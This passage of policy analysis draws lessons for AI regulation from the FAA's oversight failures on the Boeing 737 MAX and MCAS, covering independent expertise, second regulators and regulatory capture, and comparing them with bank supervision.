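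The FAA's mistake suggests that a public body needs its own experts most when it decides what to examine. A regulator that understands a feature and knows what a routine test should show can leave that test to the company. But Boeing's description of MCAS helped persuade the FAA that the software was minor, so the agency had little reason to ask questions that might have exposed the danger. The 2020 law requires FAA staff themselves to examine the assumptions behind critical new features, but they still have to recognise such a feature when a manufacturer describes it as a small change. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if a developer said that a new version differed little from the last one and needed no further tests.

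A second regulator can help when the first one misses something. China, the EU and Canada grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did. European regulators reviewed Boeing's repairs independently and cleared the aircraft to fly in January 2021, two months after the FAA. They could disagree with the FAA only because they had their own engineers and the legal power to keep the plane out of European airspace.

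Dickinson's prediction of capture fits aviation better than banking. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed regulatory capture for the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing, and the cases in which managers overruled their own engineers support that view. Bank supervisors took many years, but they exposed the faults in a system they had designed and then restricted it at the banks' expense. They had confidential data from every large bank and staff who understood the models, and no single bank's success mattered to them as much as Boeing's did to the FAA.
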